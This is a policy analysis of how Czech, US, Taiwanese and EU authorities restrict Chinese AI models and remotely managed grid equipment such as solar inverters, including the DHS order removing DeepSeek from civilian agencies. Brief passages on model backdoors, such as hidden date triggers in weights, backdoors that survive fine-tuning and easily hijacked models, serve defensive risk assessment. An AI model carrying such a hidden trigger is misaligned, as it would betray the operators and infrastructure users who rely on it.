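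This is close to the Irish regulator's reasoning about TikTok, but the Czech warning also covers system data. A power company therefore has to consider who can see its network diagrams and equipment settings, which the GDPR does not cover.

The agency's best argument is that most states, including the Czech Republic, lack the capacity to check complex products regularly and effectively, especially when the manufacturer manages them remotely. Buyers must therefore also consider whether they trust the manufacturer and the legal system it operates in. This applies well to a hosted AI model, since a test proves little if the developer can replace the model the next day.

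Some of the supporting evidence is weaker. The agency cites a study of thousands of Chinese academic publications, which it describes as focusing on simulated attacks on European and American power grids. But engineers in many countries simulate grid failures to prevent them, and the agency does not explain in its warning how to tell such work from preparation for an attack.

A new Czech cybersecurity act took effect on 1 November 2025 and kept both warnings in force. It assigns regulated organisations either higher or lower duties. According to NÚKIB's *Protiopatření podle nového zákona o kybernetické bezpečnosti* (2025), those with higher duties must include the warnings in their risk management, and newly regulated ones have a year to do so. For those with lower duties this is mostly voluntary, though they may have to reflect a warning in their supplier contracts. NÚKIB can also issue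 binding orders, including a temporary ban on particular equipment after an inspection finds faults, but treats these orders as a last resort.

### One power company's risk analysis

Suppose a large Czech electricity distributor has higher duties under the act. It has bought a maintenance planner from a software firm in Prague, and the planner sends work orders to a Chinese developer's hosted model. It owns some solar plants whose inverters the Chinese manufacturer manages remotely. Its engineers also run a downloaded copy of Qwen on a disconnected server.

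NÚKIB's *Metodický materiál k varování ze dne 3. září 2025* (2025), the guidance on the September warning, sets out what the distributor has to do. The distributor first lists the services and information it needs to protect, then the equipment, staff and suppliers they depend on. For each supplier, it asks who services the equipment, which subcontractors are involved, and where the data goes throughout its life cycle. It should also check who owns the suppliers, with particular care if a company is registered in a tax haven.

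The distributor then examines its network traffic for connections to Chinese addresses or activity that fits Chinese working hours. This would probably reveal the inverters but could easily miss the planner, because the work orders go first to the Prague firm's server, and only that server contacts China. To find the Chinese model, the distributor would have to read the contract or ask the firm.

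Next, it calculates the risk. The guidance suggests this formula:

**Risk = value of the asset × threat × vulnerability**

The value reflects how much harm a leak, failure or false command would do. The vulnerability reflects weaknesses such as poor encryption, missing logs or a faulty tool for remote administration. The distributor sets both itself, but the state has set the threat at High, and a manager who thinks Western governments exaggerate the reach of Chinese law cannot lower it.

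With invented scores from 1 to 4, the planner might score 3 each for value, threat and vulnerability, which multiply to a risk of 27. The inverters might score 4, 3 and 4, for a risk of 48. If the distributor accepts no risk above 20, it has to act on both. Reducing the planner's vulnerability to 2 would lower its risk to 18. The inverters' vulnerability would have to fall to 1, which would lower their risk to 12.

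The agency prefers operators to remove the risky product if they can do so without disrupting their services. The distributor could ask the Prague firm to switch to a model on a European host, perhaps even the same Chinese model. Security measures should not cost more than the harm they prevent, so if replacing the inverters is too expensive, the distributor could put them on a separate network and block all unnecessary connections. It could also allow remote administration only at agreed times, from known devices, by identified people, and log each session. The distributor may accept a risk, but must record and monitor it, and the agency considers this suitable mostly as a short-term solution.

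Neither warning covers the Qwen server, because no data leaves it and nobody in China administers it. The distributor would still have to consider flawed or malicious output in its ordinary security work, but the state has not set a threat level for that risk.

If the distributor buys through public tenders, its analysis can also justify excluding a technology. The distributor must be able to prove that the exclusion is necessary, so the agency advises it to compare the risk of products covered by the warning with the risk of those that aren't.

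The method's weakness is its heavy reliance on the company's own judgement. Two distributors could give the same inverter different vulnerability scores, so one might remove it while the other keeps it. But the method distinguishes between the planner and the Qwen server, which a rule based only on the model's country of origin would not.

### Volt Typhoon

The best evidence that China wants the ability to disrupt foreign infrastructure comes from the United States. In May 2023, American agencies and their allies issued the first joint advisory on the methods of Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name that year for a group of Chinese state hackers. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, published a second advisory, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), on 7 February 2024. The advisory's co-authors included the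 NSA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and Australia's signals intelligence agency.

Spry Squared's *CISA Alert* (2024) quotes the agencies as confirming that the hackers had broken into the IT networks of several infrastructure organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. In some networks the hackers had kept their access for at least five years. According to Industrial Cyber's *Global security partners issue cybersecurity advisory on state-sponsored Chinese hacker group*, they studied the victim beforehand, got in through a flaw in an internet-facing network device, and then usually connected through the victim's own VPN, the system that lets staff work remotely. Once inside, they used the administration tools already on the network, so they looked much like ordinary staff.

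CISA and its partners inferred from the hackers' actions that the group was preparing for "disruptive or destructive cyberattacks" in a major crisis or conflict with the United States. A local water utility has few secrets that would interest an ordinary spy, and the agencies saw the hackers positioning themselves to move from office IT to operational technology. There is no public case of Volt Typhoon cutting off power or water. The evidence that China was preparing an option to attack is strong, but it doesn't show that China had decided to attack.

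China's government denied involvement, and a Chinese state cybersecurity centre blamed a ransomware gang. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Americans at a closed meeting in Geneva had taken remarks by Chinese officials as an indirect admission, linked to US support for Taiwan.

The latest official US assessment, from ODNI (2026), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, still ranks China as the most active and persistent cyber threat to US infrastructure networks, according to WaterISAC's *The U.S. Intelligence Community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment Highlights an Increasingly Complex* (2026). But it does not mention Volt Typhoon by name, as BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (2026) points out. The 2025 edition did, and described a "campaign to preposition access on critical infrastructure", MeriTalk reports. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence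 Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) criticises the new edition for understating cyber risks.

Leaving out the name means that the detailed public evidence is now almost three years old. It does not retract the finding, and nothing suggests that the hackers have gone.

The Czech evidence is mostly about espionage. In its report on 2025, the country's counter-intelligence service called Chinese state hackers a long-term threat to Czech diplomacy, while the sabotage it discussed was organised from Russia, according to Týden.cz's *BIS varuje před sabotážemi či kyberútoky, ohrožení ČR terorismem je ale nízké* (2026). Czech operators therefore have local evidence of the risk of data theft, but must rely largely on the American case for that of a deliberate blackout.

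### What a trusted supplier's access would add

Volt Typhoon commonly got into networks through devices from Fortinet, Ivanti, NETGEAR, Citrix and Cisco, according to CRN's *US Agencies Warn About Network Devices 'Frequently Exploited' By China-Linked Hacking Group*. All five are American companies, so a ban on Chinese suppliers or Chinese AI models would not have kept the hackers out. Replacing old devices and installing security updates would have done more to stop them.

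The hackers managed without a supplier's access, so that access is also less valuable to China than it first appears, but it would still save them a good deal of work. Volt Typhoon had to study its victims one by one. A manufacturer that already administers its customers' equipment has valid logins, so it does not have to find a flaw in each network. Its connections look normal, and it can send the same command to thousands of customers at once.

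However, the state has more to lose by using a supplier than by using hackers. Beijing can deny that it controls a group of hackers, but if a company's own servers sent the command to shut down a foreign grid, the company would probably lose most of its business abroad. China would have little reason to accept that loss for a minor gain, though lost exports might matter much less in a war over Taiwan.

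Volt Typhoon may have relied on hacking because few Chinese suppliers held useful positions at American utilities, so the case doesn't show that China prefers hacking to using suppliers. The hackers would find far more such suppliers in Czech rooftop solar power.

### Chinese solar inverters

An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that homes and the grid use. On the same day as the September warning, the Czech agency NÚKIB published *Čínské střídače v malých fotovoltaických elektrárnách představují potenciální bezpečnostní hrozbu* (2025), which estimates that 95% to 99% of the inverters in small Czech solar plants (up to 10 kilowatts) come from China. The Czech Republic bills electricity in an unusual way that favours a special type of inverter, and Western companies cannot compete on price in such a small market.

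The inverter connects to the internet through a part called a data logger. Manufacturers require this connection for their ten-year extended warranty. It regularly sends data to servers in China and allows remote control. The agency accepts that this is partly legitimate, because manufacturers repair faults remotely. The same connection also lets them switch an inverter off or replace its firmware, the software built into it. Neither the customer nor the Czech distributor can see what an update contains.

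In 2024 the Chinese company Deye remotely disabled inverters in the United States and other countries without the users' knowledge or consent. Accounts of the reason differ, and one common explanation is a commercial dispute over where dealers could sell them. If that is right, the incident is a poor example of state sabotage, but it still shows that a manufacturer can remotely disable equipment it has sold.

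The agency considers it "almost certain" that China could carry out destructive attacks on the Czech grid through its suppliers. It estimates that the grid could withstand a sudden loss of up to about 3,000 megawatts. To reach that limit through rooftop plants alone, an attacker would have to switch off at least 300,000 inverters of 10 kilowatts each, on a day sunny enough for all of them to be running at full power. Including larger solar plants would make the attack easier, as would the growth in small plants that the agency expects.

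The attacker would not have to be Chinese. Some manufacturers take months to fix a reported flaw, and others never reply. The agency says that inverters with serious unrepaired flaws are connected to the Czech grid now, and that a criminal could use these flaws to take over whole fleets of them.

The warnings do little about this, because they bind power companies but not households with rooftop panels. Frank Bold (2024), a Czech law firm, had already found that the rules then in force did not properly address the cybersecurity of most renewable plants. The agency's proposals for households include replacing Chinese data loggers with European ones and adding security conditions to solar subsidies. The Czech solar association told pv magazine (*Czech cybersecurity agency warns against Chinese solar inverters*, 2025) that reducing dependence on imports would require incentives for European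 manufacturing.

A few months earlier, in May 2025, Reuters reported that American experts who took apart Chinese-made inverters had found communication devices not listed in the product documents. They also found such devices, including cellular radios, in some batteries. A cellular radio could bypass the owner's firewall because it would not need the owner's internet connection.

Reuters relied on two unnamed people, who did not identify the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had examined. The US Department of Energy replied that undocumented functions might have no malicious purpose, but that buyers needed to know about them. China's embassy in Washington objected to what it called the generalisation of national security and the smearing of China's infrastructure achievements.

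In August 2025 the US Federal Highway Administration also told officials that undocumented radios had turned up in certain foreign-made inverters and battery systems. This gives the story some official support, but no government has published a technical report that would let others check it, and no one has publicly shown that a manufacturer used a hidden radio to interfere with a grid. Some of the radios might be unused modems left on circuit boards that a company builds for several products. The remote connection through the data logger is a better-documented risk and is enough by itself to justify restrictions.

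A law Lithuania passed in November 2024 blocks remote access from China to solar, wind and battery installations above 100 kilowatts. Owners can keep Chinese equipment if they cut off the manufacturer's control. In 2026 the European Union instead limited public funding for projects that use inverters from high-risk suppliers, according to *Chinese energy technologies face further pressure as US declares emergency* (Láník, 2026).

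### Which lessons apply to an AI model

The developer of a hosted AI model, like the maker of a remotely managed inverter, receives data from the customer, can change the product at any time, and can switch it off. If the power company's maintenance planner depends on a model in Hangzhou, the developer could withdraw the model as suddenly as Deye disabled its inverters. Blesk's *Šéf kyberúřadu varuje* (2026) reports that Lukáš Kintr, the head of the Czech agency, has called for a central "plan B" in case Chinese technologies stop working. For an AI service, the plan could simply be to keep a tested copy of another model ready.

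Automatic updates create a similar risk even if the model runs on the customer's own server. An agent program might fetch new weights or code from its developer. The data would stay on that server, but the developer could change how the agent behaved. A power company could remove most of this risk by turning off automatic updates and testing each new version before installing it.

If a downloaded model never connects to the internet, its developer cannot read its prompts, switch it off or send it a command. The Qwen copy on the power company's disconnected server should therefore be judged on the research on backdoors, not on Deye or Volt Typhoon.

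An engineer can open an inverter and find a radio, but nobody can identify a hidden trigger in a model's weights with the same confidence. However, someone can contact the radio at any time, while the trigger has to be something that will eventually appear in the model's input, such as a date.

The danger of many failures at once applies only partly to AI models. A single command can make thousands of inverters drop off the grid together. Disconnected copies of a model could also react in their thousands to the same date, but each could do only what its operator had permitted.

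The Volt Typhoon hackers relied on tools and logins they found inside the network. Any AI agent with broad permissions, including an American one, would be a convenient tool for such an intruder, even if its developer were trustworthy.

### Taiwan's ban and the EU's proposal

Taiwan acted earlier and more strictly than the Czech Republic. On 31 January 2025 its Ministry of Digital Affairs told government agencies, critical infrastructure operators, public schools and state-owned companies not to use DeepSeek. The ministry said that DeepSeek was a Chinese product and that using it involved sending data across borders and a risk of leaks.

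Taiwan has better reasons than most governments to be strict, since China claims its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. A Taiwanese power company would be an obvious target in a war, so even a small chance of Chinese access could be unacceptable. But the ministry's concern about data crossing borders explains a ban on DeepSeek's app and API much better than a ban on a copy of the model that runs offline. To justify banning an offline copy, Taiwan would have to cite the danger of hidden behaviour in the model, or the need for a simple rule that officials can enforce without inspecting every installation.

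NÚKIB lists Taiwan among ten countries and territories that had acted against DeepSeek by April 2025, and argues that their variety shows an objective assessment of the risk. But they agreed less than this implies, since Italy, for example, acted over privacy, while Taiwan banned DeepSeek from infrastructure on security grounds. Some governments may also have copied others rather than examined the app themselves.

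In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would let it make such decisions for the whole EU. The Commission could identify countries that pose a cybersecurity concern and restrict high-risk suppliers from those countries in critical sectors. Mobile networks are the clearest immediate target, but the proposal covers information technology more generally, so it could eventually affect AI services too.

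SP ČR (2026), the Czech Confederation of Industry, objects that the criteria are mainly political. It says the Commission could use vaguely defined "non-technical risks" to label an entire country and exclude its suppliers from the EU market. It warns that even the United States or Israel could be targeted, and that banning established suppliers could itself threaten the security and continuity of services. The confederation represents companies that would have to pay for replacements, so it has an interest in a narrow law.

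Its complaint about vague criteria is fair, but purely technical criteria would miss the problem the Czech agency describes, because an inspection cannot show what a manufacturer will later do with its remote access. The Commission could address part of the objection by restricting particular kinds of access, as Lithuania did, before it excludes a supplier. For AI, that would mean separate rules for a model hosted in China and a copy that runs offline.

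The proposal cannot become law until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text. It is unclear how far they had got by early December 2026.

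## The US order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies

A US order that became public in October 2026 requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, along with other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order is stricter than the Czech warning about DeepSeek, which exempts copies that run offline. A US agency has to apply for an exception to keep even a disconnected copy.

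The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued the order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Congress passed after a dispute over Russian antivirus software.

### The 2018 Act and how officials have used it

In September 2017 DHS directed civilian agencies to remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Moscow company. Such software can read almost any file on a computer and receives constant updates from its maker. DHS argued that Russian intelligence services could compel Kaspersky to help them under Russian law. Kaspersky denied having helped any government with spying and challenged the ban in court, but lost. The 2018 Act grew out of this directive, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*.

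The Kaspersky ban is a good precedent for restricting a hosted AI service, which gives its developer access similar to Kaspersky's, but a poor one for restricting downloaded weights.

The Act set up the Federal Acquisition Security Council, made up of officials from several agencies. A senior official from the White House budget office chairs it, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. People inside or outside the government can refer a supplier or product to the council, which then reviews public and non-public information. It can recommend exclusion, which stops purchases, or removal, which takes a product out of systems that already use it.

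The council cannot issue the order. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that DHS decides whether to issue it for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for defence agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies.

The Act's definition of supply chain risk covers the danger that someone will sabotage a product, add an unwanted function to it or extract data through it, in order to spy or disrupt. The government therefore doesn't have to show that a supplier has done anything wrong. The supplier gets notice of the council's recommendation and 30 days to object. If the official still issues the order, the supplier can ask the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, to overturn it.

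DeepSeek would probably find that difficult. The D.C. Circuit has already read the Act broadly, upholding the Pentagon's use of it to remove Anthropic, an American AI company, from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

The first exclusion and removal order under the Act concerned Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company. The Director of National Intelligence's office applied it to intelligence agencies and to systems that hold especially sensitive intelligence. The order took effect on 11 July 2025 and has no end date, but the office did not publish it until 18 September, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025).

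Mondaq's *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains* reports that the published order against Acronis contained no justification and referred to a notice the government had sent the company. The public never learned what Acronis had done, if anything, but outsiders can check the reasons DHS gave for its DeepSeek order.

### What agencies have to do

The cover of order 2026-01 gives 24 July 2026 as its original release date. DHS filed the public notice on 19 October, and it appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, the next day, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026). *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026) also describes the order as issued in July and disclosed in October. Agencies therefore had nearly three months to act on the order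 before the public knew about it.

Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) quotes the order at length. The order applies to the civilian agencies of the executive branch, some of which run critical infrastructure. The Federal Aviation Administration directs air traffic, the Department of Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, and the Bureau of Reclamation operates the Hoover Dam.

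The order leaves out the agencies' national security systems and those that hold compartmented intelligence. The Act makes the defence secretary and the Director of National Intelligence responsible for those systems, so the omission doesn't mean that DHS considers DeepSeek safe on them.

The ban on purchases took effect immediately and extends to agencies' lists of approved products, service providers' equipment lists and online marketplaces, so managers can't avoid it by ordering from a catalogue. According to Bot Mutiny, the purchase ban names DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products, while the removal instruction also names third-party products. The difference probably matters little, since an agency is unlikely to buy a product it would then have to remove.

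Agencies must remove the products immediately or seek an exception. An agency seeking one must write to CISA within 60 days of the order being issued. It must give a "compelling justification", such as that removal would harm mission-critical work or the national interest, and should describe other ways to reduce the risk. CISA approves or rejects the request in writing.

The notice does not specify when the 60 days began. If they ran from 24 July, the period ended on 22 September, four weeks before publication; if they ran from publication, agencies have until 19 December. The July date fits the word "issuance" better, and agencies presumably received their copies then. But if the period did start in July, a software company with a DeepSeek model in its product could not have read the order in time to tell its government customers that they needed an exception.

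Until agencies have removed the products, DHS encourages them to monitor traffic in and out of their networks, keep more logs, add controls against data theft and flag unusual activity. Monitoring traffic could reveal a phone that contacts DeepSeek's servers but, as in the Czech example, could easily miss a product whose maker forwards the prompts.

The order may not have removed much. NASA and parts of the Commerce Department had already told staff in early 2025 not to use DeepSeek, and DHS has not published a count of the products that agencies found.

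The order also names only one developer. An agency could replace DeepSeek with Moonshot's Kimi, run on Moonshot's own service, and send its prompts to another Chinese company without breaking this order, though other federal security rules would probably forbid it. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wants a broader ban. In the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), he promotes his No Adversarial AI Act, which would ban AI models from all "foreign adversary" countries on federal systems.

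### The risks that DHS gives as reasons

*DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reports DHS's allegation that DeepSeek's models "present multiple threat vectors". Most of the specific risks listed in the order come from DeepSeek's hosted service and apps, and would not arise if an agency ran the models on its own computers.

DHS first states that DeepSeek's servers are in China. DeepSeek's privacy policy, which DHS cites in a footnote, confirms that the company stores users' data there. This is the best-supported statement in the order, but it does not apply to a copy of the model running on a server in Virginia.

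DHS then argues that Chinese law gives the state's cyber and intelligence services "extensive authority" to access private companies' infrastructure. For servers in China, this fairly summarizes the National Intelligence Law and the more specific data and cybersecurity laws. The argument doesn't depend on the disputed claim that Chinese law binds companies operating abroad, because DeepSeek's users send their data to China themselves. It would apply to the model's weights only if the state could also order DeepSeek to alter them before publication, which is a different power from accessing its servers.

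The next risk DHS identifies is the collection of personal data. It says that people who create an account on a "DeepSeek-hosted" version give DeepSeek personal information, and that DeepSeek may also track them and fingerprint their devices (recognise a device from its combination of settings). DHS limits this risk to the hosted service. DeepSeek's privacy policy and NowSecure's tests of the iPhone app, both of which DHS cites, largely support its account.

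Prompts are a more serious risk for a government. DHS warns that officials or vendors who type prompts into DeepSeek's applications "may" send sensitive data to China, and that this could produce "actionable intelligence" on Americans or government programmes. DHS could have been firmer about the transfer, since DeepSeek states that it processes prompts in China. This risk, too, disappears if the agency runs its own copy of the model.

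Only one of the stated risks clearly concerns the weights. DHS writes that "the models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Agencies can scan a model's files for malware, and nobody has publicly demonstrated a backdoor in DeepSeek's weights. There is better evidence for the vaguer "security vulnerabilities", since US government tests in 2025 found DeepSeek's models much easier to hijack than American ones. That is a good reason not to use the models in agents with access to email or pump controls, but a weaker reason to stop staff from using them to summarise public documents.

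Finally, DHS cites research by NowSecure that found "multiple critical vulnerabilities" in DeepSeek's iPhone app. NowSecure analyzed a version from early 2025, about eighteen months before the order. The flaws were in the app, so they don't affect the model's weights running in other software.

The House committee's 2025 report is the weakest of the known sources because it presents the unproven transfer of data through China Mobile as a finding. When DHS published the order, Moolenaar welcomed it and cited the report. The order gives the committee's conclusions more official weight but should not count as independent confirmation of them.

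DHS may have stronger evidence that it did not publish. It says it reviewed the council's recommendation and "affiliated evidence", and the council can consider non-public information. Based on the public evidence, DHS makes a strong case against DeepSeek's hosted service but a weak one against the model weights.

In an advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI also accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting "billions of tokens" from American models to train their own, "likely with Chinese government awareness". China has dismissed such claims. The order predates the advisory and does not rely on it. Even if true, the allegation would not show whether a DeepSeek model would leak an agency's data.

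### Products "developed using DeepSeek implementations"

In software, an implementation is usually a working version of something. "DeepSeek implementation" therefore most naturally means any copy of a DeepSeek model that someone has set up to run, no matter who set it up or where it runs.

On that reading, the order almost certainly covers an agency that uses a DeepSeek model on an American cloud, even though DeepSeek would not receive the prompts. Microsoft or Amazon would be the third party, and its service would depend on running a copy of the model. DHS cites NowSecure's findings about the app, but its order appears to ban the alternative NowSecure suggested to businesses.

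A fine-tuned copy is one that someone has trained further for a particular purpose. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. The order probably covers this version too, because most of what the model can do still comes from DeepSeek's weights. DHS could at least cite the risk in the weights, since experiments have shown that backdoors can survive further training.

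It is much less clear whether the order covers a separate model trained on DeepSeek's answers. In 2025, Nvidia, the American chipmaker, trained some of its Llama Nemotron models partly on answers from DeepSeek's R1. Producing those answers required running R1, so the models were literally "developed using" a DeepSeek implementation. But they do not contain DeepSeek's weights or send DeepSeek any data. Training on R1's answers could have passed on some of its biases, but not any malware in its files.

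The narrower reading seems better, because the risks DHS describes come from using DeepSeek's service or running its model. Under the wider reading, agencies would have to investigate the training data of every model they use, and many developers do not publish it. DeepSeek's own small models are a clearer case. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on R1's answers and published them under its own name, so they are DeepSeek products even though other companies made the original weights.

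The same words could also cover ordinary software. Suppose a programmer asks a DeepSeek model to write part of a billing system, checks the code and sells the system to an agency. The system contains no AI model and never contacts DeepSeek, but the programmer developed it "using" a DeepSeek model. DHS probably did not want agencies to remove every such program, and agencies probably could not find them. Reviewing the code's security would do more good than tracing which model helped write it.

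The DHS order needed some wording to cover third-party products. Without it, an agency could have removed the DeepSeek app and still used another company's chatbot that sent every question to the same servers in China. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, points out that third-party implementations are hard to track.

DHS could make the rule clearer by limiting it to products that contain a DeepSeek model or send requests to one. Suppliers could then list the models in each product and where they run. This would still ban the American cloud service and Perplexity's copy, but not Nvidia's models or the billing system. If DHS's main concern is data reaching China, it could also allow copies of DeepSeek models on approved American servers, subject to the same security tests as other models.

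### Intelligence and defence systems

Congress had already barred DeepSeek's app, and any successor service, from the intelligence agencies' national security systems in December 2025, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. The law requires the Director of National Intelligence to write standards for removing the app, including from systems that contractors operate. Agencies can make exceptions for national security work and research if they take steps to reduce the risk.

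This provision covers less than the civilian order, although it protects more sensitive systems. It bans an application or service, a description that fits DeepSeek's app and website well. It may not stop an analyst from running downloaded weights on an isolated computer, and the research exception would probably allow that anyway. Intelligence agencies have good reasons to study a Chinese model, including to look for backdoors.

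The annual defence law of the same month separately requires the Pentagon to exclude and remove AI developed by DeepSeek or High-Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek. Because this rule concerns who developed the AI, it fits downloaded weights better than the intelligence provision does.

Congress can restrict a named product by passing a law, while DHS can act under the 2018 Act without a new vote. An order is quicker to issue and easier to change than a law, but Congress can debate a law's wording in public before it takes effect. Such a debate might have exposed the problem with the phrase "developed using".

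### How the ban reaches contractors

The order does not ban private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026), but companies that sell to the government may have to follow it under their contracts.

The usual clause is 52.204-30 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government purchasing. Under this clause, a contractor may not provide a prohibited product to the government or use one "as part of its performance of the contract", according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*. The contractor must also check SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, for new orders at least every three months, and make a reasonable inquiry into whether it uses a banned product. The clause also applies to subcontractors. DHS has included it in a broader security clause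 in its own contracts.

If a telecoms company runs a network for a civilian agency, the clause forbids its engineers from using a DeepSeek model to diagnose faults on that network, because they would be using it to perform the contract. The clause probably doesn't apply if only the marketing department uses DeepSeek, to write advertisements for home broadband.

A water company that supplies a federal courthouse and schedules repairs across the city with a maintenance planner built on DeepSeek would be a harder case. The pipes serve thousands of homes as well as the courthouse, so the planner would help the company perform its federal contract, but only slightly. After the Acronis order, the National Law Review concluded that contractors would have to guess what counts as prohibited "use" unless the officials who write the purchasing rules clarified it. It was also unclear whether contractors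 had to report every use they discovered.

Congress set a stricter rule for Huawei in 2018. Agencies generally may not hire a company that uses Huawei equipment as an important part of any system, even one unrelated to government work. The DeepSeek clause covers only work on the contract, so a company can in principle keep using DeepSeek for its other customers.

Many contractors will probably drop DeepSeek altogether, because keeping two sets of software costs money and a company that wrongly certifies compliance can lose its contract or face a fraud claim. The order could therefore affect more infrastructure than its wording suggests, especially at large telecoms and power companies with federal customers.

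The order will have much less effect on small utilities. A town waterworks may depend on federal grants or loans, but the purchasing regulation governs contracts, not grants. A waterworks with no federal contract can keep using a planner built on DeepSeek unless its suppliers remove the model for other reasons.

### China's reply

Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded on 20 October that China opposes "the overstretching of the concept of national security" and the politicising of technology and trade, Chan reports. She promised that China would protect its companies' legitimate rights and interests. DeepSeek did not immediately comment.

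The criticism that the order overreaches has some merit for the third-party wording, which can be read to cover products that pose none of the dangers DHS describes. The criticism is much weaker for the ban on DeepSeek's own service. Governments have an ordinary interest in deciding where their officials send documents, and South Korea had restricted DeepSeek on government computers as early as February 2025.

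Beijing also chooses suppliers on security grounds. In 2014 China's procurement office left Kaspersky and the American company Symantec off its list of approved antivirus suppliers, three years before the United States acted against Kaspersky. The week before Mao spoke, China had proposed restrictions on exports of certain advanced AI models.

Her reported remarks did not answer DHS's main point, that Chinese authorities could obtain the prompts DeepSeek stores in China. China's embassy in Washington had earlier given an assurance about Alibaba, but it covered only data located abroad. To reassure foreign governments, Beijing would have to explain when its agencies can demand prompts stored in China and give foreign customers a way to challenge those demands.

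## The dispute over restricting private operators

The DHS order binds civilian agencies and, through their contracts, some of their suppliers. But private companies run most American infrastructure, and local governments run most of the water systems. As of early December 2026, no federal rule appears to prohibit these operators from using a Chinese AI model. A Justice Department rule on personal data comes closest. It can stop a company from sending customers' records to a Chinese-owned AI service, but it doesn't restrict the model itself.

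### The Justice Department's data rule

The rule, Part 202 of Title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations, took effect on 8 April 2025. It limits deals that would give people or companies tied to a "country of concern" access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data. CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule* lists the countries as China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba.

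Under the definitions on eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, any company based in China is a "covered person". A foreign company is also covered if covered persons own at least half of it, as with the Singapore subsidiary of a Hangzhou developer. Lawyers disagree about whether the National Intelligence Law reaches that subsidiary, but American customers have to treat it as a covered person either way. A subsidiary incorporated in the United States usually falls outside the definition, unless the department designates it by name.

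The rule bans the sale of bulk data to covered persons. It allows vendor, employment and investment agreements, which it calls "restricted transactions", if the American company meets security requirements written by CISA. A vendor agreement is any deal to supply goods or services, expressly including cloud computing, for payment or something else of value. The law firm Jackson Lewis gives the example of a data-processing contract with a technology company whose majority owner lives mainly in China. A subscription to a hosted AI model also fits the definition.

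The restrictions apply only above certain amounts. A company adds up everything it has shared with the same supplier over the previous 12 months, according to ReadRegs' *Title 28 · DOJ*.

| Type of data | "Bulk" means more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other molecular data, such as proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
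| Health | 10,000 people |
| Personal finances | 10,000 people |
| Certain combinations of personal identifiers | 100,000 people |

A company that breaks the rule risks a civil fine of $368,136 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Wilful violators face up to 20 years in prison, according to the *Data Security Program cheat sheet*. A company can apply for a licence for a restricted deal.

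### A water company's billing complaints

Suppose a private water company in Ohio uses an AI service to draft replies to billing complaints. The company sends the service each complaint along with the customer's name, bank details and payment history. The service belongs to a Singapore company wholly owned by a Hangzhou developer, so the supplier is a covered person and the subscription is a vendor agreement.

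Bank details and payment histories count as personal financial data, for which the threshold is 10,000 people. If 800 different customers complain each month, the company shares 9,600 people's records in a year and can send them freely. At 900 a month it shares 10,800, and the agreement becomes restricted. A mailing list of names, addresses and phone numbers wouldn't count, however long it was. Smart meter data could reach a threshold sooner, because a meter reading linked to an address arguably gives a device's precise location, for which the threshold is 1,000 devices.

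Above the threshold, the company has to keep the supplier from seeing data that identifies anyone. Encryption can't do this for a live prompt, so the company would have to remove names and account numbers, including any in the complaint, though changing supplier would probably be easier.

If the company runs the same model on its own servers, no covered person sees the records, so the rule doesn't apply even if the company gives the model every customer's file. Running it on an American cloud would normally avoid the restrictions too. But if the cloud company employed engineers in Shanghai who could open bulk customer records, their employment could be a restricted transaction.

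Like the GDPR, the rule leaves a large gap for infrastructure. The water company could send pump settings and pipe maps to Hangzhou without limit because they are not personal data.

### What the Commerce Department can do

The Commerce Department can act against a product regardless of what data it handles. Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in 2019, lets the department block a transaction in information technology from a company under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction if it poses too great a risk to critical infrastructure or national security. The order defines a transaction to include installing or using the technology, so the department could in principle ban the use of Qwen even on a disconnected server.

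In 2024 the department used this power to ban Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software to private American customers, seven years after DHS removed the software from federal agencies. In January 2025 it used the same power against Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars. Fedasiuk cites the car rule as a precedent for rules on AI models that American cloud companies offer.

A ban on downloadable weights might fail in court. The emergency-powers law behind the order does not let the president block imports of "informational materials", and in 2020 two federal judges relied on that exception when they stopped the government from restricting TikTok. Downloadable weights might also count as informational materials, though no court appears to have ruled on this.

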